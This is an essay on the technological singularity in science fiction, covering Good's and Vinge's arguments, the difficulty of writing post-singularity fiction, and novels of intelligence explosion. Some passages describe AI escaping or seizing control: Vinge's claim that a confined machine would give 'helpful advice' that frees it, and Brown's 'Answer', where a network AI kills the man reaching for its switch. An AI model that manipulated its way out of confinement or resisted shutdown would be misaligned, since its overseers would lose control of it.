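# The singularity in science fiction, and stories in which an AI holds humanity back from it

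## What the singularity is and how science fiction came to it

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed future point at which intelligence greater than human drives technical progress beyond what people can predict or control. This intelligence could be a machine, a network of machines, or people who have enhanced their own brains. Researchers disagree about whether it will happen. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea in essays from the 1950s onwards, but science-fiction writers had parts of it well before then. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the name, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science-fiction novels.

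Some novelists put the singularity at the climax of the plot. Others set their stories afterward, and these are usually called post-singularity fiction. In a smaller group of stories, a machine stops people from passing a set limit in intelligence or technology. "Gatekeeper AI" is a convenient label for such a machine.

The word comes from mathematics. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, a mathematical singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, and physicists' models put one at the centre of a black hole. Science fiction borrows the term loosely, and Vinge (2005) said in *Talk for USENIX'05* that nothing need become infinite. He meant that the rules change, and that what follows is harder to foresee than the results of any earlier advance.

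### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were combining three separate ideas about the singularity, and he stated a modest and a strong form of each.

Accelerating change is the idea that each advance in technology speeds up the next, so progress keeps getting faster and the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. In its strong form, the idea is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to estimate when artificial intelligence will arrive. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is the idea's best-known advocate.

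The event horizon view of the singularity takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and in this view, the future will become stranger than most science fiction once that ends. In the strong form of the view, the future becomes completely unpredictable, because someone would have to be as intelligent as a better mind to predict what it would do, just as they would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to predict its moves.

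An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an intelligent machine designs a better one, which then designs a better one again. The modest claim is only that this loop exists, while the strong claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average, so that improvements multiply at the speed of electronics until they reach physical limits.

Although the modest forms of these ideas support one another, the strong forms conflict. A forecast that extends today's curve of computer power to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, contradicts both the strong horizon view and the strong explosion view. The first holds that nobody can describe the world after that arrival, and the second holds that progress will then leave the old curve. People still confuse these ideas, despite Yudkowsky's complaint. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,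 said that humanity was now in the singularity, and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, but a listener who had Vinge's horizon in mind would have heard a much larger claim.

### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion has the clearest argument behind it. Alan Turing came close to that argument in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him as expecting thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Turing's machines improved by learning. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of machines that design machines.

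Good (1962) described an early version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper one. Science would then advance faster than ever before, which Good guessed would happen in 1978.

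Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed this into a few sentences, which later writers have quoted ever since. The steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
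4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. The definition makes the machine a better designer than any human engineer, but it does not guarantee that the machine can design something much better than itself, or that its successor can do the same, because each gain may be harder to find than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but gave no reason why the gains should continue. The philosopher David Chalmers took up the argument in *The Singularity* and credited it to Good. His lecture version ran from AI to AI+ to AI++, with each step holding only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something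 gets in the way. A critic who heard the lecture, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objected that Chalmers would not define any of the three terms. The objection is fair, but it has less force against Good, who required superiority at everything and so did not need a single scale of intelligence, though he did need such a machine to be possible.

Good was mostly optimistic. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles later machines, built by other machines, would use. In doing so he touched on the horizon idea eighteen years before Vinge's first article on it.

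Good also said he took fiction seriously. He thought it curious that writers outside science fiction so seldom made the point about a last invention, and he recalled a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. In the 1962 paper he also worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. So the first full statement of the intelligence explosion already included the possibility that a machine might stop it.

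### Vinge's two statements

Vinge said in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He had been thinking that soon after a machine matched human intelligence, people would no longer supply the creative impetus, and the results would be in some sense unknowable. In January 1983 he made the case in about 900 words for *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and fiction. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that the prospect already haunted science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future.

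The fuller argument came ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, addressed a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March, and forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He named four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
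- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge gave specific dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the previous thirty. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, an estimate based largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. As of October 2026, that period has not ended.

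Yudkowsky classes Vinge with the event horizon, but Vinge's 1993 essay draws on all three ideas. It takes its dates from a trend line, its mechanism from Good, and its conclusion from the event horizon. Stan Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge acknowledged the remark as a precursor but distinguished it from his own idea, because von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge insisted that a singularity required minds greater than human, and that without them there would be only a glut of technical riches.

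Several terms recur in the fiction. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Vinge distinguished a weak kind, a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong kind that differs in quality, and he doubted that a thousand years of high-speed thought would bring a dog to any human insight. Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence rises from about human level to far above it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a takeoff hard if it takes hours or days and soft if it takes years. An upload is a human mind copied into a computer and run there, so it can in principle be paused, duplicated or merged with another. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose abilities or form no longer count as human.

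Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people at the time supposed, in which case the hardware of 1993 was up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware would then level off, and people would live in a golden age in which progress had stopped. But if the singularity is possible, he argued, no government can prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that bans the work only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

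He also argued that locking the machine up would fail. A machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He had similar doubts about building rules into the machine's mind, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

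The obstacles Vinge lists are laws, customs, prison walls and built-in rules, all of which humans must impose. His list does not include a machine already powerful enough to enforce a ban on everybody at once. Gatekeeper stories start from this missing case, where his argument from competition does not apply because the machine can stop any rival from reaching the singularity first.

### The idea before the name

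Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872) includes both a fear that machines will succeed humans and a ban to prevent it. The narrator reaches a country whose people have destroyed every machine less than 271 years old and forbidden new ones. They were persuaded by a learned book, which argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that machines might later become highly conscious even though they had little consciousness now. The citizens keep the old machines in a museum, as Time's *The Mind in the Machine* recalled about a century later. Butler does not imagine a loop in which machines design other machines. In his book people breed them, much as bees help clover reproduce. His satire is also partly about how far a clever man can take an argument by analogy with Darwin. Still, Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) named its ancient war against thinking machines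 the Butlerian Jihad, and Vinge cited the ban in *Dune* as the sort of law that could not work.

By 1929, Wright's story "Automata" had described machines that design their own offspring. It ends with human extinction. The chapter *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* compares the story with Butler's, since in both only destroying the world's machinery could have prevented the machines from taking over.

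Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) is about a page long. An engineer throws a switch that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine, and a colleague asks it whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now. When the engineer lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses it shut. This is Vinge's second route to the singularity, in which a computer network wakes up. The hard takeoff is immediate, and humans lose control in the same instant. The machine's power comes from combining many computers rather than from self-improvement. Because the story is a joke, it can end at the singularity without describing what comes next.

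Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) continues from where Brown stops. In 2061 two drunken technicians ask a giant computer, Multivac, whether anyone can reverse the universe's running down, and it replies that it has too little data to answer. People put the same question to its successors over the following ages, while spreading through the galaxies, leaving their bodies, and finally merging their minds with the computer. It finds the answer after the stars are dead and nobody remains to hear it. The story clearly describes the loop, since in the later episodes each machine designs and builds the next without human help, and it even includes something close to uploading. It lacks the explosion, because each of these machines serves for a million years or more before its successor takes over. It also lacks the horizon, because the computer stays patient and obliging throughout and a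 reader in 1956 could understand its purposes to the end.

### The word becomes a label

After 1983 the term spread quickly into stories and arguments about them. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story in *Analog* in which one character asks whether another has heard of Singularity. By 1994 *Science Fiction Eye*, a magazine of criticism, was describing the idea as an illness whose sufferers dismissed microelectronics and genetic engineering as doomed trades. In Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker vows that people will one day control the singularity as they learned to control fire. A character in his *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world ends.

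In 2005 Vinge estimated, from impression rather than a count, that about half of modern interstellar adventure had posthuman or transhuman players in the background, often so that the author could explain why they stayed out of the story. That same year Jack Dann and Gardner Dozois published *Beyond Singularity*, an anthology from a mass-market science-fiction publisher, which suggests that the word "singularity" alone could by then sell a paperback. James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel followed in 2012 with *Digital Rapture*, whose title echoes MacLeod's joke. It mixes fiction with nonfiction and, according to the SF Encyclopedia, includes Vinge's 1993 essay.

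The label is applied broadly. Most of the stories that Dann and Dozois chose were recent, but the oldest, Brian Aldiss's "Old Hundredth", dates from 1960, more than twenty years before Vinge's panel. Under the same heading, the SF Encyclopedia also discusses Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), a novel in which every human and animal on Earth suddenly becomes far more intelligent and computers play no part in the change. A book can carry the label without an intelligence explosion, or without a machine, and readers have to work out which of the three claims its author had in mind.

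## Why the future after the singularity was thought impossible to write

Vinge met this problem as a young writer, long before he had a name for it. He had planned a story about a man who tries out an IQ amplifier, with some experiments on chimpanzees along the way. As Vinge recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), his younger sister said the plot sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story first, as "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). When he later submitted a story about a superhumanly intelligent man, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a note saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story.

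Campbell objected to a single character, but by 1983 Vinge had extended the objection to the whole future. In his *Omni* article, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts, he wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later he described writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay within known science, as running into "an opaque wall across the future". In the 1930s Olaf Stapledon could set his fantasies millions of years away. Vinge's contemporaries found that careful extrapolation led to superhuman minds within decades, before even an empire of a few planets could arise.

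Vinge never laid the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Minds greater than human will exist soon.
2. People cannot understand such minds, or the world that they make.
3. A story needs characters whose reasons its readers can follow.
4. An honest writer of science fiction extrapolates, and so writes about the future that the evidence points to.
5. Nobody, therefore, can honestly write a story about the far future.

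The Australian writer Damien Broderick (2012) wondered whether there might be no range of possible human histories left for forecasters as well as novelists to model.

### Whether the event will come soon

Vinge was less sure of this than his essays suggest. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human limits. Vinge wrote in to say that he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely scenario. The next most likely, he thought, was that there would be no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

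The novelist Jo Walton thinks the expectation is silly. Writing in Reactor (2008), she compared Vinge to someone in 1950 who saw that top speeds had risen from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century, and so expected faster-than-light ships by 1983. Jets in 2008 flew only slightly faster than in 1950. She is right that single technologies level off. But Vinge's argument rests on computers rather than jets, and her claim that computers were only incrementally better than in 1987 was doubtful then and is more doubtful now.

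Even a long delay before the singularity would not make the traditional space story plausible, because a writer who sets a human empire in the year 12,000 has to suppose that nobody builds a superhuman mind in ten thousand years. According to Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, an author who leaves the singularity out must justify its absence, and so is in a way still writing about it.

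The demand for honesty doesn't rule out stories about a future without superhuman minds, since Vinge himself ranked that outcome second. He told Jonathan Worth, for *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* (2004), that such a story, if well written, is like a simulation with certain ground rules, so that readers may recognize the early symptoms of a scenario if it ever arrives. Readers surely get more from these simulations if writers cover many scenarios than if they all write about the likeliest one.

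Worth also heard the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow ask the British novelist Charles Stross whether *Frankenstein* would have been a better book if Mary Shelley had got the biology right. Stross suggested that maybe she was right for her time. Writers can meet that standard without knowing what is coming. Stross's opinion is useful here because he wrote *Accelerando* (2005), perhaps the best-known singularity novel, and does not expect a singularity. He used the line "Santa Claus doesn't exist" in *Three arguments against the singularity* to answer readers who took him for a zealot.

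### Whether people could understand greater minds

In the 1998 debate, Vinge reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is a much weaker claim than that the future would be impenetrable. The economist Robin Hanson, who had started the discussion to get Vinge to state his claim precisely, gave up in some frustration. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once superhumans existed.

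Hal Finney challenged the popular comparison in which posthumans are to people as people are to insects. A butterfly has no understanding in the human sense, he wrote, but its instincts amount to a working model of the world, which leads it to flowers and away from large animals. That model is accurate enough about humans for a butterfly's purposes, since humans are large animals and some do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have benefited even more from people. By the same analogy, humans might correctly predict a few things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their mental lives.

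That July, Hanson (1998) had already complained in *Incomprehensible Minds* that the ant comparison implies a terrible failing in the sciences of mind, even though they have developed many useful concepts for describing how minds work. Damien Sullivan (1998) made a more technical objection. Given enough time and memory, all general-purpose computers can carry out the same computations, so no new programming language can compute anything that the existing ones cannot. Sullivan thought that minds might have reached a similar ceiling, with faster and better-stocked minds possible above the human one but none of a wholly different kind. Someone replied on the list that the laws of nature may allow some thought processes that people could not follow in detail even in principle, but still wanted to know whether a superintelligence would baffle people always, sometimes or never.

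Sullivan's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, which no reader has. If somebody could in theory work through a superhuman thought in a billion years, that does not help a novelist put it on the page. Finney's argument is more useful for fiction because it separates what a mind does from what it is like to be that mind. A novelist can write a posthuman as a danger, a landlord or a trading partner, but Campbell's complaint about the inside of such a mind still holds.

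Sullivan returned to the subject in September, suggesting that superhuman things already surround everyone. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and argued that large companies already do much of what people expect from linked posthuman minds. If so, novelists have long faced the problem of writing about superhuman things. They often write about companies and wars, usually by following one person caught up in them.

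### What a story needs from its characters

Pawel Frelik, a scholar of science fiction, wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that fiction set after the singularity has to make the new order feel alien but still comprehensible. He was reviewing *Digital Rapture*, a 2012 anthology, and was surprised by how few of its stories felt alien. He was sure of only one, Stross's "Nightfall", and added two others with a "probably" and a "maybe".

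*Quotidian Science Fiction* (Hay, 2019) argues that the strange inventions in a science-fiction text gradually become things its readers can explain, and that such texts thereby dramatize how people are always becoming posthuman. This is a good description of how readers learn to follow a difficult novel, but it does not answer Vinge, because whatever a reader has worked out by the last page was never beyond human understanding.

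The argument also has a simpler gap, which is that readers need to follow only some of the characters. The SF Encyclopedia notes that authors often give a posthuman world one or more untypical central characters whom today's readers can sympathize with, such as the far-future version of the mathematician Ada Lovelace in Masaki Yamada's *Ada* (1994). Even if every premise holds, the argument rules out only a novel that superhuman minds narrate or carry by themselves. A novelist can still set a story among such minds, alongside them or before they exist.

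### Admitting the paradox and writing anyway

Stross complained that Vinge had left a turd in the punchbowl of science fiction, which nobody who wanted a drink could now ignore. Raulerson (2013) builds his account of the period on that remark in *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*. He argues that Stross, Doctorow, Ken MacLeod, Greg Egan and others accept Vinge's premise but reject his idea that "you have to be there" to write intelligently about the singularity. They acknowledge the logical paradox, usually playfully, and depict the singularity directly anyway. In *Accelerando*, for instance, uploaded travellers aboard a ship the size of a soda can disagree in a simulated pub about whether the singularity has happened.

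Raulerson partly agrees with Vinge. He thinks that earnest, checkable prediction in Asimov's manner may be finished, except on a very small scale. This limited claim seems about right. Irony doesn't make a superhuman mind easier to understand, but readers of ironic fiction know not to expect a forecast, so its writers have no duty to extrapolate honestly.

Some critics read the singularity as a picture of the present. Raulerson, in *Singularities*, treats it as a "metaphorical construct" that gives shape to the anxieties and hopes of the turn of the millennium. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, calls it an elastic metaphor and takes up the critic Steven Shaviro's suggestion that it is a fantasy of finance capital. Stephens is thinking of the trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. He says that this trade is now inseparable from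 computers and communications networks, that only complex equations can represent it, and that it seems to run by itself although it rests on human dealings. In these ways the market is much like a world run by machines whose decisions people can't understand.

If this is what the authors are doing, the wall doesn't stop them, because their real subject is something readers already live with. But critics can read almost any invented future this way. Stephens himself quotes Fredric Jameson's remark that the boldest imaginative leaps turn out to be projections of the writer's own moment, which would apply to galactic empires too. The reading also doesn't address Vinge's forecast, which he meant literally. Walton recalled being astonished by the afterword of *Marooned in Realtime*, where Vinge claimed to believe in what she had taken for a terrific story idea.

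It is hard to say whether the argument stopped anyone from writing. Walton blamed it for a shortage of the books she liked best, with aliens, spaceships and technology that readers can imagine, though she allowed that the shortage might be just a fashion. Worth found a "crisis of confidence" in 2004, with most new stories turning to fantasy, alternate history or a very distant future. He cited the anthropologist Judith Berman, who had surveyed stories from 1999 and found many of them nostalgic and wary of new technology. None of this shows that Vinge's argument was the cause, since a change in readers' tastes would have had the same effect.

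### Skipping the event

Vinge first dealt with this problem by having his characters skip the singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), they use bobbles, spheres inside which time stands still. He had introduced these in *The Peace War* (1984), where the people who control the technology use it to take over the world. In the sequel, people who entered stasis at different dates come out some fifty million years later, on an Earth with a changed landscape, unfamiliar animals and no other humans. They plan to restart civilization, but somebody murders one of their leaders by shutting her out of stasis while the others sleep. She lives out her life alone on the empty planet, keeping a journal.

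The detective therefore has two mysteries to solve, the murder and the disappearance of the human race. The characters suggest ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens. The last people to enter stasis saw the most of the period before the disappearance, and in a speech that Stephens quotes, one character reasons from the trend. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence. The speaker guesses that by the middle of that century they could reach any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years after that, they would still have had goals, but none that the survivors could understand.

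Vinge solves the murder but leaves the disappearance unexplained. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) describes the missing people as having fled to unknown transcendent realms, but the SF Encyclopedia says more carefully that Vinge implies this. Stephens thinks Vinge surrendered here, and that the best he could do was to leap past the event and practise a kind of archaeology. That is fair, though archaeology suits Vinge's argument well. The survivors know about the accelerating progress before the singularity and the empty planet after it, which is as much as Vinge thinks anybody can know about the event.

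The book leaves out everything in between, including every mind that went through the change. When Walton reread it, she found that the plot, the ideas and the other characters had worn fairly thin, and that she went back to it for the journal. The journal is about a woman alone, and it would work just as well if a plague had emptied the planet.

### Limiting thought by region

For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) Vinge changed the laws of physics. How well anything can think depends on how far it is from the centre of the galaxy. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry describes four concentric regions, which Vinge calls the Zones of Thought:

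| Zone | Minds that can exist there | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths, at the core | None | None by thinking beings |
| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Human-level minds and limited AI | Slower than light |
| Beyond | Superhuman AI as well | Faster than light |
| Transcend, at the outer edge | Godlike minds called Powers | Faster than light |

Abilities improve gradually with distance from the core, so machines in the upper Beyond far outperform those in the lower Beyond. The limits depend on location and apply to every species. A ship that sinks from the Beyond into the Slow Zone loses its faster-than-light drive and its computers' most advanced functions, and its crew may never get out. A civilization that wants to become superhuman moves outward. Stephens and Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* both observe that Vinge now divided the world by space, after dividing it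 by time in the earlier novels.

This lets Powers and people live in the same century, and the plot depends on the distance between them. Human researchers wake the Blight, a Power that has slept for five billion years, and it begins to destroy or absorb millions of civilizations. The one thing that might stop it, the Countermeasure, is near the bottom of the Beyond, on the planet of the Tines, doglike creatures who think only in packs, each pack forming a single person. The rescuers have to fly downward into regions where their machines, and those of their pursuers, work worse and worse, so Vinge can give a few humans a real part in a war among Powers. At the climax the Countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outward, which strands the pursuing fleet and defeats the Blight by changing the physics it needs to think.

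The zones also allow for a far future without superhuman minds. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place about 30,000 years before the first book and entirely within the Slow Zone, where nobody can build a superhuman machine and nobody knows why. Readers of the earlier novel know that the Beyond is close by, but the characters never find out, and at the end the surviving spacefarers plan their next voyage away from it.

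Civilizations in the High Beyond sell goods that people lower down cannot make, even when they understand them, and take raw materials and art in exchange. Sullivan compared this to the West trading with the rest of the world, with literacy, reliable contracts and general trust in place of the physics. The galaxy's information network also resembles the computer networks of the 1980s and early 1990s. Vinge seems to have made the Beyond readable partly by building it out of things his readers knew.

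Stephens calls the zones an admission of defeat for a writer of hard science fiction, because Vinge does not and could not explain the physics that allows faster-than-light travel. A more serious problem is that Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where no superhuman machine can exist, so Vinge's own forecast is false in this universe. He was able to write interstellar adventure again by assuming away the forecast that had stopped him. The Powers stay mostly offstage, and readers know them by what they do to smaller minds.

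### Watching from among the unchanged

Other authors keep the superhuman minds but tell the story from the viewpoint of less intelligent characters. The SF Encyclopedia traces this approach back to stories about animals, among them "Bookworm, Run!". The story's chimpanzee becomes only as intelligent as a human, so readers can understand him throughout. Mark Olson, reviewing the story for a Boston-area fan group, noted that all the chimpanzee really wants to do is read. People of low intelligence serve the same purpose in *Brain Wave*, as do people immune to the change in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985).

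Stross and Doctorow used the method for farce in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), which Frelik covered in the same review. About a billion people remain on Earth, and everyone else has joined the cloud, a society of linked minds that runs on dismantled moons and planets. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who dislikes both technology and people, is among those who stayed. Jury service takes him to Libya, where he catches a nanovirus that turns him into a sensing device for an alien ambassador, mostly because speaking Welsh has exercised his throat in the right way. He ends up in the cloud, testifying before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body.

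The Welsh vowels are a good joke, but they also show why such a story is hard to write. Godlike posthumans have no obvious need of a potter, so the writers have to invent a reason to need him. Frelik enjoyed the book enormously but thought its plot and psychology were thin. He wondered whether this was deliberate, because people who can adjust their personalities with sliders may have no conflicts deep enough to drive a novel. A bystander like Huw cannot settle the question, because he knows only what the posthumans choose to tell him about their motives.

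### Stopping short, or keeping the event away

Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) takes readers close to the singularity but stops before it. Contact lenses overlay images on nearly everything in San Diego, doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease, and drugs sharpen the mind. The plot concerns a new system of mass mind control. In a scene quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books, one character explains a broken machine to a boy named Juan. When her explanation turns mathematical, Juan just saves it. Vinge keeps the incomprehension small enough for readers to share by placing it between two people in a conversation.

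The mysterious Rabbit appears only as a projected image and may be an AI. Vinge never settles the question, so readers cannot tell whether the singularity has already begun. This uncertainty fits his 1993 prediction that the event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. But he gives up any account of what follows the singularity, and he takes a risk that writers of galactic-empire stories avoid, because readers can soon check his guesses. The essay was already comparing the novel's privacy problems with those of Google Glass, computerized spectacles that had not yet gone on sale.

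Authors can also prevent the singularity in their stories. Vinge does this crudely, with a nuclear war, and *Dune* does it with a legal ban. Others use a gatekeeper AI, as Stross does in *Singularity Sky* (2003). The singularity has already happened when that story opens, and the superhuman mind that emerged from it leaves people human enough to write about.

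## Stories that follow the intelligence explosion as it happens

Vinge skipped the singularity, stopped short of it or moved it to another part of the galaxy. Other writers have told it from start to finish. They had to explain why the gains in intelligence would keep coming, which Good's argument did not, because the plot depends on how fast intelligence grows and whether anybody has time to interrupt it.

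### Fizzle, steady growth or explosion

A short equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = k · I^p

Here I is the level of intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets how productive improvement work is at the start. The exponent p measures the feedback. If a mind becomes 1% more intelligent, its intelligence then rises about p% faster.

A machine with I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year begins by improving at 10% a year, whatever the value of p. With t as the time in years, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2, I = e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and I = (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5.

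| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | unbounded |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so some limit missing from the equation has to take over before year ten. With p = 1, the machine doubles its intelligence about every seven years for as long as the equation holds. With p = 0.5, which is the fizzle, the machine never stops improving, but its percentage gains shrink. By the time it is four times as intelligent as at the start, it is improving at only 5% a year.

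It is hard to tell in the early years which case one is in. If p is 1.1, intelligence becomes unbounded in year 100, but in year 9 it is only 2.6, compared with 2.5 if p is 1. It is also easy to confuse a high k with a high p. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a "reproduction number", similar to the one for an epidemic, and improvements compound from one development cycle to the next only when it exceeds 1. In the simplest version of that model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether improvements compound. Similarly, doubling k in the equation above moves the explosion from year 10 to year 5 if p is 2, but doesn't cause one if p is 1 or less.

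Economists call a quantity like p an elasticity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) split it into two effects for AI. First, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. Second, they make AI systems more capable, which helps those systems find the next improvements. Progress accelerates without extra researchers or chips when the two effects add up to more than 1. The first effect is usually weak. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because ideas get harder to find, so Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

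The sum can also exceed 1 for a while and then fall. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing needed for that process, the total only halves, and then the growth spurt ends. So a story about an intelligence explosion needs a strong feedback loop and a way around each bottleneck.

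### Two explosions inside the body

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and thought the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. The fourth was biology, which Greg Bear and Ted Chiang both used in their fiction.

Bear published "Blood Music" as a short story in *Analog* in 1983 and expanded it into a novel two years later. Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a Californian biotechnology company, secretly turns some of his own white blood cells into simple computers. His employers order him to destroy his work, so he smuggles the cells out by injecting them into himself. They multiply, rewrite their own genes and become intelligent. They begin by repairing their host, improving his eyesight, posture and strength, and only later discover that there is a world outside him. A friend of Vergil's, a doctor, kills him, but by then the cells have reached other people. In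 the novel they go on to convert most of the life in North America, including people, into one enormous thinking mass.

Cell division alone could explain much of the speed. A cell that divides once a day has more than a trillion descendants after forty days, which is ordinary exponential growth, with p = 1. This would look like an explosion to the man whose blood the cells live in. Bear's cells also redesign themselves, which could push p above 1, but the story would work almost as well without that.

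The intelligence explosion in Bear's story needs more and more living matter. One body can hold only so many cells, so Bear has them spread to other people and then across a continent. The last limit he imagines is physical reality itself, which strains under so many minds observing the world from so small a space. The cells then leave for a form of existence in which thought needs no matter.

The company could have stopped all this while the cells were still in the laboratory. It sensibly ordered them destroyed, but left the job to the one man who wanted them to survive. Once the cells have spread, people can talk to them but have nothing to threaten them with.

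Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent man. The narrator of Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is such a man. After Leon Greco nearly drowns under ice, doctors treat his badly damaged brain with an experimental hormone that regrows nerve cells. The treatment leaves him far more intelligent than he was before the accident. He volunteers for more, escapes when the CIA takes an interest in him, and steals another dose.

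So far Greco has no loop, since each jump in his intelligence comes from an injection that somebody else invented. The loop starts when further doses become too dangerous. He designs a private language to think in, comes to understand how his own mind works, and begins to reprogram it. Cunningham and colleagues would count only this second stage as self-sustaining, because the first depends on an outside supply. The second stage is also limited, because he still has to do all his thinking with one human brain.

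The doctors could have stopped Greco by withholding the drug, but no ordinary person can stop him after he escapes. Reynolds, another patient, can because he had the same treatment. Greco wants knowledge for its own sake and Reynolds wants to rescue humanity from its problems, and each concludes that the other is in his way. Reynolds wins by planting a set of associations in Greco's memory and then speaking one word. The word destroys Greco when he works out what it does to a mind like his.

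Chiang does not quite refute Campbell. Greco tells readers that he has grasped a vast pattern and describes how that feels, but he never shows them the reasoning that led him to it. The duel is easier to follow because two people want incompatible things and one of them has prepared better.

### Twenty minutes behind a warehouse

The growth in both of those stories takes weeks or more, but in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* it takes an afternoon. Williams wrote most of the novel in 1994 and published it online in 2002. The machine's inventor, Lawrence, has spent ten years developing a series of talking computers governed by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must also obey people and protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with a higher law.

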